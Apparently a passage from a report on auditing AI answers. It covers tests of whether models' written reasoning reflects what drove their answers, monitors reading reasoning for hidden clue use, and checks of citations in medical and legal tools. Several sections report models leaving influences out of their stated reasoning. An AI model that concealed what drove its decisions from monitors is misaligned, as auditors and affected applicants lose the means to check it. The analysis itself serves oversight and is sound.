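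This is a fair objection to calling such explanations false, but it matters less to an auditor, who wants to know whether a colleague's opinion or an applicant's postcode changed the result. The auditor can't learn that from an explanation that omits the postcode, even if everything it mentions also affected the result.

One remedy is to tell the model to disclose such influences. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tried this on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without special instructions, 20.7% of responses mentioned the hint. That figure includes runs where the hint didn't change the answer, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference (21.8%). When the prompt told them to look for hints and report them, every response in the main experiment reported the hint.

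Mehta then gave the same instruction with 220 questions that contained no hint, and the models reported a hint in 150 of them (68.2%). As a check, the instruction had a very high detection rate and a very high false-alarm rate. It may also have made the models easier to mislead. In a further comparison, the share of answers that followed a wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%, and accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. Mehta didn't match the questions across the two conditions, so differences between the questions may explain some of the change.

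### Deleting the clues that an explanation cites

The hint test looks for influences that the explanation leaves out. An explanation can also cite things that had no influence. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, looked for these in six models, using 150 questions from MedQA, the set of medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked again. Their score for model *m* on question *q* is the share of deletions that changed the answer:

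score(*q*, *m*) = |{*c* ∈ *C* : *A*(*q* without *c*) ≠ *A*(*q*)}| / |*C*|

Here *C* is the set of cited concepts, *A*(*q*) is the answer to the full question, and *A*(*q* without *c*) is the answer to the question after concept *c* is deleted from it.

One case concerns a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the most likely finding, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts: the facial features, the heart defect, the mother's substance use, DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive parathyroid gland. Deleting the facial features or the mother's substance use did not change the answer, but deleting any of the other three did, so the score was 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues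 call the first two "post-hoc rationalisations", meaning reasons the model added after reaching its answer.

Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The paper concludes that most of the cited concepts didn't drive the decision, but this doesn't follow. In the newborn's case, the face and the heart defect both point to DiGeorge syndrome. A doctor who relied on both would keep the diagnosis if the notes omitted the cleft palate, and this wouldn't show that the doctor had invented a reason.

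Suppose a model diagnoses a syndrome whenever it finds at least two of four signs, and a patient has all four. The model cites all four, and all four count towards the decision. Deleting any one leaves three, so the diagnosis never changes and the score is 0, even though the explanation is entirely faithful. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that deleting a term can leave redundant cues in place. They would have to delete several terms at once to distinguish redundant cues from irrelevant ones.

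The score can also be too high, because a model's answers vary from run to run. In a separate experiment, Bolla and colleagues asked every question ten times, and on average about 12% of the runs differed from the usual answer. The paper doesn't describe a control in which the researchers repeated the question without deleting anything, so some of the 23.3% may be ordinary variation. The newborn's case may be an example, since GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when it got a reworded version with the same clinical details. The case as printed also never mentions DiGeorge syndrome, so it isn't clear what the researchers deleted when they removed that concept.

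Both problems help explain what the paper calls the correctness paradox, in which the score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. An easy case with several clues pointing the same way tends to produce a correct answer that survives any single deletion. An answer that the model barely favoured changes easily and is also more likely to be wrong. A low score may therefore indicate an easy question rather than a false explanation.

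The paper also found that the score was lower when a model gave the same answer more consistently across repeated runs, with a correlation of −0.466. It concludes that consistency is a misleading signal. This bears on self-consistency, the method of sampling one model several times and taking its most frequent answer. But people use self-consistency to get more accurate answers, and the correlation says nothing about accuracy. The paper's own averages do:

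| Model | Accuracy | Consistency of answers | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| MiniMax | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.23 |

Across the six models, accuracy and consistency have a correlation of about 0.98. These averages can't show whether one model's more consistent answers are more likely to be correct, but they give no reason to dismiss consistency as a sign of accuracy.

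The concepts a model cited in two runs on the same question overlapped by only 3% to 13%, depending on the model. Some of the difference is probably wording, such as "cleft palate" in one run and "facial defects" in another. Even so, the list of reasons recorded in a patient's file is one of many that the model could have produced for the same answer.

### Which steps changed the answer

Another approach is to interfere with the written reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning didn't produce the answer.

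The results depended heavily on the task. On three sets of mostly school-level science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. The researchers also planted errors in the reasoning. One problem asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When they changed the 24% to 20% partway through, the model clearly used the altered figure. It calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer.

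Low reliance on the steps can be harmless. On the easiest science set, the model was right 96% of the time with or without reasoning, so there was little for the reasoning to change. The test can only show that the answer didn't depend on the explanation, which may still be true and may even match the process inside the model.

On a given task, a stronger model's answers depend on its written reasoning less often. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. Lanham and colleagues propose that a model relies less on reasoning when it can answer confidently without it. The models they tested are old, but this explanation should also apply to newer ones. A bank that upgrades its model may therefore get better answers but written explanations that had less influence on those answers.

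*Legibility is Not Interpretability* asks whether a reader can tell which steps mattered. To find out, the researchers stopped the model after each step and let it finish 50 times from that point. The importance of a step is the change it makes to the chance of the final answer:

importance = P(final answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − P(final answer | reasoning before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The first, about the set-up, didn't change the chance that the model would reach its final answer. The second, about the position of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%, because it led the model to a sign error.

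Judge models were poor at spotting such steps. The researchers counted a step as important if it shifted the chance by more than ten points, and fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test did. Off-the-shelf judges scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Models the researchers trained for the task did much better on wrong answers. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger ones rated most important, 55% to 60% met the ten-point threshold. For correct answers, only 8% to 16% did.

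A step can also be necessary and still have an importance of zero, because a capable model would have written it anyway, so the measure doesn't show that the other 98% of steps were useless. The tests used small Qwen models on maths problems, and the judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so a leading model might judge better. The researchers didn't test human readers.

They combined their measure with the hint test. A small Qwen reasoning model judged whether someone had behaved badly in each of 100 stories. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt included a hint in the form of an opinion on the case, the share fell to 15%, and the model's verdict agreed with the opinion 95% of the time, up from 37%. In most of these cases, the model still wrote out its reasoning, but no step had much effect on the verdict.

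### When the model needs its written steps

Many of these results come from tasks that a model can do without writing out any working, such as following a professor's opinion. A long calculation, by contrast, depends on the intermediate results the model has written. Emmons and colleagues (2025) studied tasks of this kind. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, they found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

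METR tested the idea with harder clues. It took maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts and that had whole-number answers, so lucky guesses were very unlikely. It then added clues that the model had to work out, such as one disguised as a programmer's note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR sorted the clues by how often the model could solve them without writing any steps.

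Among 21,272 runs with clues that the model couldn't solve without written steps, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly hid the use of the clue, and it wasn't sure about those three. This result depends on a relaxed definition, under which a run passed if the reasoning either mentioned the clue or showed every major step of working it out. For example, a model that showed itself counting the characters and adding 4,002 would pass even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. The models often failed under a stricter rule that the reasoning must mention the clue, even when the clues were complex.

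METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning and decide whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did about as well on clues that were trivial to follow. This is encouraging, but clue use is easier to detect in competition maths, where a right answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious if the reasoning contains no real solution. A one-line judgement about a loan or a job applicant doesn't need long working, so the lack of it wouldn't show that the model had used a clue.

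METR expects complex behaviour to be visible in a model's reasoning, but warns that simple influences may leave no trace. For example, a model may agree with a user's opinion, or take a protected characteristic into account when reviewing a CV, without its reasoning showing this. The experiment was also artificial, because the prompt pushed the models to use the clues.

### What an auditor can infer from a saved explanation

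Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan, and its stated reason is that repayments would take 52% of the applicant's income, above the bank's limit of 45%. An auditor can look up the income, recalculate the repayments and read the bank's policy. If all three match the explanation, the refusal follows from the policy. The auditor can therefore use the explanation to verify the refusal, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation.

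The auditor can't infer that nothing else played a part. An explanation that doesn't mention the applicant's surname is weak evidence that the surname had no effect, because such a simple influence can leave no trace. To find out, the bank can run its own version of the hint test by changing only the surnames on, say, 500 past applications and counting how many recommendations change. It also needs to rerun the same 500 unchanged. If 4% of the recommendations differ on the plain rerun and 9% differ with new surnames, the surnames probably matter. The test measures how the system behaves across many applications, but it doesn't show why the system refused a particular person.

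An unprompted mention of an improper influence deserves more weight than silence. If the model mentions in its thinking text that the branch manager wants the loan refused, the auditor has good reason to investigate. If the prompt told the model to list possible influences, the mention deserves much less weight, because Mehta's models often reported hints that weren't there.

For a long calculation, such as repayments at several interest rates, the intermediate figures probably fed into the result. The auditor can test this by changing one figure in the saved reasoning and having the model continue from there. If the final figure changes to match, the model used that step. If it doesn't, the model may have corrected the error or may not have needed the step.

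These tests are possible only if the bank has kept the full prompt with any attached documents, the reply, the model version and settings, and the thinking text if the supplier provides it. An explanation that an employee requests weeks later can't replace these records, because the model would write it after being shown the decision, and the new text might have little to do with how the model reached its original recommendation.

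## Checking answers against external sources

A citation gives the reader something to check outside the model. In tests from 2024 to 2026, models that search the web nearly always gave working links, but the linked pages often didn't support the claims they were cited for. Even a page that supports a claim can be out of date or apply to a different kind of patient.

### Five questions about a source

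Suppose again that the patient has a GFR of 38 and the model replies that the limit for metformin is 2,000 mg a day, twice the right figure. This time it cites a source. The doctor has five questions to ask, and each example below passes the earlier questions but fails its own:

1. **Does the source exist?** The model may cite a leaflet that nobody ever published.
2. **Does it contain the claim?** The model may cite a real page about metformin that covers storage and gives no maximum dose.
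3. **Is it current and authoritative?** A hospital handout from before the 2016 review might give 2,000 mg for any "moderate" reduction in kidney function. It contains the figure but is out of date.
4. **Does it apply to this case?** Today's European limits do include 2,000 mg, but for a GFR of 45 to 59.
5. **Are several sources independent?** If a manufacturer misprinted 2,000 mg against the band for 30 to 44 and two pharmacy websites copied the leaflet, the doctor would find three current sources that fit the patient, all resting on one misprint.

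*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, makes a similar distinction. It argues that a list of citations often shows only that the sources exist, and not always reliably. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with American and Dutch doctors, some doctors checked answers by assessing the reliability of the cited sources, which gave them a sense of security. This checks a source's authority, but a reputable source may not contain the claim.

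A real case may describe a legal rule that a higher court has since abandoned. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), who tested commercial legal research tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example from Lexis+ AI. Its answer about abortion law relied on a standard that the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The answer linked to a real case that no court had overturned, and the database showed a favourable symbol next to it, but the case described the overruled decision.

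*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that finding a legal text isn't enough, and that a separate check should determine whether the text justifies the claim in its context. The proposal still needs testing on real answers.

### Support and truth

A claim can have support and still be false, or be true without support:

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
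|---|---|---|
| **The source supports it** | 1,000 mg, citing the current product information | 2,000 mg, citing the misprinted leaflet |
| **The source doesn't support it** | 1,000 mg, citing a page about storage | 2,000 mg, citing a page about storage |

A support check separates claims that the cited sources support from those they don't, but a patient needs true claims separated from false ones. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and that the cited sources support 720 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. A check that never misjudges support will flag 70 false claims and 180 true ones. It will pass the other 750, of which 30, or 4%, are false. Judging support more accurately can't lower that error rate, because the remaining errors are in the sources.

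Researchers differ on whether to measure if an answer is true, if its source supports it, or both. Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong or if it cites a source that doesn't support it. A correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage would count if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, measured only support. (This is a different team from the one that tested 95 models on patient records.) They argue that even experts may disagree about whether a medical claim is true, but a reader with access to the source can judge whether it supports the claim. MediEval, a benchmark that Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) describe in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, records both whether a claim is medically true and whether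 the patient's record supports it.

### From documents to a support score

Many products search for documents before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search program picks passages by matching keywords or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The model then receives the passages with the question.

Giving a model external sources can make its answers much more accurate. *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* checked answers to 130 neurology questions against American guidelines, running each question four times. Giving GPT-4o a fixed set of documents raised its share of correct answers from 60% to 87% and lowered its share of wrong answers from 12% to 4%. The remaining answers were inaccurate but not plainly wrong. Another model with online search was right 67%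 of the time and wrong 11% of the time. Because the models differed, this result can't show whether the fixed set was better than the web.

Documents in the prompt improve an answer without showing which claims in it are still wrong. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* therefore proposes checking and correcting each claim after the model has written it. The usual procedure for such a check has five steps:

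1. Retrieve documents on the subject, or open the ones that the answer cites.
2. Split the answer into single claims. Wu and colleagues, for example, split a sentence that gave the rate of a disease for men and for women into two claims.
3. Match each claim to a passage.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. A person or a judge model can do this.
5. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

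A model might answer, "At a GFR of 38, the maximum dose of metformin is 2,000 mg a day. Do not give it at a GFR below 30. It can cause lactic acidosis. Patients should take the tablets with food." The checker retrieves the European dose limits and a notice about lactic acidosis.

| Claim | Matching passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum at a GFR of 38 is 2,000 mg a day | 1,000 mg a day at a GFR of 30 to 44 | Contradicted |
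| No metformin below a GFR of 30 | No metformin below a GFR of 30 | Supported |
| Metformin can cause lactic acidosis | Manufacturers must monitor cases of lactic acidosis | Supported |
| Patients should take it with food | None found | Unsupported |

support score = supported claims / all claims = 2/4 = 50%

The claim about food is ordinary advice, but it lowers the score as much as the dangerous dose does. An organisation that acts on the score needs to know which claims failed, and whether they contradict the source or are just missing from it.

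A stricter measure accepts an answer only if every claim in it has support. Longer answers fail this test more often because each extra claim, like each extra step in a chain of reasoning, can introduce an error.

### Where the steps fail

The search may return the wrong document. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool returned a real case by another judge, probably because the plaintiff's name was William Luther. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) has 100 questions on 4,876 passages from a criminal law handbook in the Australian state of Victoria. The choice of embedding model used for search affected results more than anything else the researchers varied. A checker who uses the same passages as the model will repeat any mistake in the search.

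Splitting an answer into claims can remove a condition. "The limit is 1,000 mg a day at a GFR of 30 to 44" may become "the limit is 1,000 mg a day", which is false for most patients. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to split answers. A doctor who reviewed 330 of the resulting claims found all of them in the original answers, along with six claims that GPT-4 had missed.

The score also depends on how claims are matched to sources. Wu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if it matched any source in the answer, so a claim with the wrong footnote could still pass. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a sound citation could fail because it didn't support a sentence it was never meant to cover. For their test of relevance, they also cut each source to 5,000 characters, which could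 remove the relevant part of a long guideline.

A source can use similar words to an answer without supporting it. A court judgment, for example, sets out each side's arguments and the lower court's decision as well as the court's own ruling. According to Magesh and colleagues, Westlaw's tool said that Alaska's Supreme Court took the view that patients can't recover for emotional harm from a misdiagnosis without physical injury. That was the trial court's view, and the Supreme Court had reversed it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) uses recent decisions of New York's highest court to build a benchmark that tests whether models can detect false legal claims that come with citations.

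Doctors don't always agree on whether a source supports a claim either. Wu and colleagues had three doctors judge 284 pairs of claims and sources. On average, any two doctors agreed on about 85% of the pairs, and GPT-4 agreed with the majority on 88%. In a separate sample of 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, doctors agreed that 105 were. Because this sample left out pairs GPT-4 had marked as supported, it doesn't show how many unsupported claims GPT-4 missed.

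Checking an answer claim by claim doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Lexis+ AI reported that a Missouri law made unauthorised camping on state land a misdemeanour, and cited a case that describes the law, but omitted that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that same case. A checker could find a supporting passage for every statement in the answer and give it a score of 100%.

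To catch omissions, the checker needs a list of the points a complete answer must contain. For metformin, the list might include the patient's dose limit, the GFR at which to stop the drug and the warning about lactic acidosis. An answer that gives only the correct dose limit would score 100% for support and 33% for completeness.

### Checks by fixed rule

Some checks need no judgement about what a passage means. A program can look up a case number in a court database, multiply a dose by a patient's weight, or search a table for two drugs that interact. The same input always gives the same result, and an organisation can test the program before relying on it.

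Using a model to check citations can be slow and produce many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, which could search for each citation, had a detection rate of 84.4% and took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, about 41% of its flags were correct. All five models had trouble with subtle errors.

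A database lookup would be a better first test of whether a case exists, but many legal databases require a subscription. Liu and colleagues point out that this puts both AI systems and some litigants at a disadvantage. They found more than 1,000 court filings with invented citations, and the number was still growing despite court sanctions.

A fixed rule covers only the question it was written for. A valid case number shows that the case exists, but not that it supports the claim. If the weight entered into a calculator is wrong, the result will be wrong even though the arithmetic is correct. An interaction table can't be used to catch a problem with a drug that is missing from the patient's list.

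A rule that filters citations can make an error harder to find. In several answers, Westlaw's tool relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases with a red flag, the database's warning that a case is no longer good law on at least one point. If so, the rule kept the overruled case out of the citations but left the false claim in the answer.

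### Early tests in medicine and law

Wu and colleagues tested five models on 1,200 medical questions. GPT-4 wrote the questions from 400 pages each of the Mayo Clinic's website, the clinical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Each model had to answer and list its sources. The paper later appeared in a journal as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). The 2024 version gives these results:

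| Model | Links that worked | Claims with support | Answers with support for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 without search | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search nearly eliminated broken links, but almost half the answers still contained at least one unsupported claim, partly because GPT-4 with search gave no sources in over 20% of its answers. Nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, compared with about 30% for the Reddit questions. A single web page could often answer a Mayo Clinic question, whereas the Reddit questions were more open-ended.

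Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools whose makers had advertised that retrieval avoided or eliminated hallucinations. Between March and May 2024, they put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, and scored the answers by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. All three did better than GPT-4 working without a legal database.

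Excluding refusals and answers without citations raises the hallucination rates. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%, so about 21% of its remaining answers were hallucinations. The share was about 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for false claims.

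LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article for legal researchers, notes that the study predates Lexis' Protégé and the newer version of Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. It also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. This shows that errors still occur, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often.

*AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* describes a later comparison in which four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored higher than lawyers on 200 research questions. The products had more trouble with questions that covered several jurisdictions or asked for specific citations.

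Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, evaluated individual claims as well as whole answers. They built eight systems by combining two search methods with four models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. Their 317 questions, on the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and a civil code in French, came from the benchmark in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026), which also has 968 claims checked by hand.

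Between 1.2% and 17.9% of claims were unsupported or contradicted, depending on the system and the law. The share of answers with at least one such claim ranged from 8% to 48%. When GPT-5 used keyword search to answer questions on the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but its answers contained 17.9 claims on average, and 20% of the answers had at least one such claim. With embeddings instead of keyword search, that share rose to 36%.

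Readers should treat the lowest figures with caution. Das and colleagues also report the share of answers that contain a contradiction, which should never exceed the share that contain either a contradiction or an unsupported claim. It does exceed it for four of the eight systems on the civil code. The best system's rate is 16.6% on the narrower measure and 8.3% on the broader one. The paper bases the two measures on different earlier methods, so they may not count the same claims. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a law firm shouldn't take 8% as the best system's error rate.

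### Citations from models that search the web

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PwC, gave 14 models 130 research questions on many subjects. The models searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program tested the links, and judge models decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence that cited it. These are the results for some of the models:

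| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks on a link and sees a page on the right subject has learned little about whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. Newer models didn't always score higher for support. GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5.

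When Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many passages.

The scoring may explain some of the fall. It tested each sentence against each of its sources separately. If a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages, neither page supports all of it, and both citations can fail even though the sentence is accurate. Reports based on more searching probably contain more such sentences. The judge models also marked a citation as failed when they were uncertain. An organisation that finds many failed citations should therefore read a sample by hand before concluding that the claims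 are false.

Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In another, based on 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tests differ in their questions and scoring rules, so a supplier's claim of 94% citation accuracy means little unless the supplier explains how it measured accuracy.

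### Several papers from one trial

A clinical trial often produces a main report and later papers on side effects, subgroups or longer follow-up. If the trial had a flaw, all these papers may share it. The Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, therefore tells reviewers to link the reports of one study and treat the study as the unit of evidence.

Krishna and colleagues tested whether models do the same. One claim they used was that the drug erenumab reduces how often adults with episodic migraine have attacks. They started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then added either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of ARISE, a separate trial.

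Each model did two tasks in separate runs. In one, it received both additional papers and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the other, it received only one of the two, weighed the evidence and marked whether that paper was independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 could identify which papers came from the same trial. On the erenumab claim and two others, it picked the independent study in all ten runs per claim. But when it weighed the evidence, it marked the later paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five runs per claim. It didn't make this mistake with exact copies.

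For two further claims, the researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the models to combine papers from the same trial. GPT-5.5's errors fell from four runs in five to none for both claims, and it still credited the independent trials. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B kept making the error in every run.

The evidence for GPT-5.5's mistake comes mainly from five claims that the researchers selected, and repeated runs on the same claim don't add new cases. The study can't show how often the error happens in ordinary use. The finding is still a good reason not to let a model count sources without instructions, especially when a drug company is summarizing evidence for a regulator.

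Registered trials have a number, such as NCT02456740 for STRIVE, so a program can do much of the grouping by matching these numbers before a model assesses the papers. When a paper gives no number, someone has to compare the study descriptions, because the paper may still come from the same trial as another.

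## When agreement between models is evidence

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when the models make the same mistakes, just as two papers from one trial are weaker evidence than two separate trials. In mathematics, panels of different models have clearly outperformed repeated runs of one model. In medicine, a panel's vote has often only matched its best member, but a hospital can still use the panel's disagreements to decide which answers to send to a person.

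### Three premises

The argument for trusting an agreed answer has three premises:

1. Each model is usually right.
2. The models fail on different questions.
3. When several models fail on the same question, their wrong answers differ.

If all three hold, an answer that several models give independently is probably right.

Suppose three models each answer 90% of dosing questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of the questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%, so the majority is right on 97.2%. In 1,000 questions, one model makes 100 errors on average, while the majority fails to give the right answer 28 times.

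If each model were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single model. If all three models failed on the same 100 questions, the majority would be right 90% of the time, no better than one model. The third premise matters most on the 27 questions in 1,000 where exactly two models are wrong. For the metformin patient whose limit is 1,000 mg, one wrong model might reply 2,000 mg and the other 500 mg. The doctor then has three different answers and knows that something is wrong. If both reply 2,000 mg, they outvote the correct model.

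The first premise holds easily on some exams. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered 96% to 98% of 233 questions correctly. The best model made only five errors, so a panel could improve on it very little.

An older test shows why the second premise matters. *Evaluating multimodal AI in medical diagnostics* used 945 multiple-choice cases with medical images. Human participants averaged 49.4%, but their majority vote was right in 90.8% of the cases. A vote among the four best models did no better than the best one alone, which scored 59.8%. Three of the four were versions of Claude 3, so they probably shared many weaknesses.

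### Asking one model several times

A cheaper method is self-consistency, which takes a vote among several runs of one model. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2023. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists the method's gains, including 17.9 points on the school word problems in GSM8K and 12.2 on the algebra problems in AQuA.

Resampling works well against random slips, because a model that miscalculates 15 × 18 in one run will probably get it right in most of the others. But it doesn't correct misconceptions, because a model that has wrongly learned 2,000 mg as the limit for every "moderate" reduction in kidney function will give that answer in nearly every run, and the majority vote will select it.

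*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how often a model is wrong even when its repeated answers agree. The study sampled a small model, Qwen3-8B, eight times on each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight answers matched on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A larger model would probably do better, but more samples wouldn't have exposed these errors, because the model had already given the same answer eight times.

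The team then looked for evidence against each unanimous answer and had the model answer again with that evidence in the prompt. The model changed only 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the test, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. By combining this challenge with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, Wang and colleagues could accept about 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers with an error rate of 9.0%.

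Resampling can still raise accuracy in medicine, but not for every model. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested it on 94 cases. A vote over ten runs raised Claude 4.5 Sonnet's correct diagnoses from 46 to 52. Accuracy didn't change significantly for Gemini 3 Pro, which went from 70 to 69, or for GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

Some researchers treat repeated runs of one model as a panel. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* put 30 patient cases to GPT-5.4 on three different days and took the majority recommendation, partly to mimic how a tumour board decides. But a tumour board brings together specialists with different training, so running one model three times is more like asking the same specialist three times.

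### A panel compared with repeated sampling

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared the two methods directly. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the test of citation checks in legal briefs.) The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, so other teams need to confirm its results.

Qwen3-235B wrote 12 solutions to every problem. Four selectors then chose from the same 12:

- **Self-consistency** took the most frequent answer.
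- **Self-scoring** had the model rate each solution from 0 to 10 and took the one with the highest score.
- **The panel** consisted of DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each solved the problem once without seeing the 12 solutions, and the selector took the solution whose answer most of them shared.
- **The oracle** picked a correct solution whenever there was one. It needs the answer key, so it only shows the highest score any selector could reach.

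The seven sets of questions included the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten options per question. These are the shares of correct selections:

| Questions | Number | Self-consistency | Self-scoring | Panel | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
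| AIME 2024 | 30 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA | 198 | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

The 20-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from six problems, 17 right instead of 11. It is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The 7.2-point gain on OlympiadBench comes from far more problems. On GPQA, the panel's lead was not statistically significant. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the 12 solutions instead, the panel again gained 20 points on AIME 2024, and it gained a statistically significant 6.6 points on GPQA.

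On AIME 2024, self-consistency reached only 43.3%, even with 32 samples from one model. A direct majority vote among four models, each answering once, reached 70.0%.

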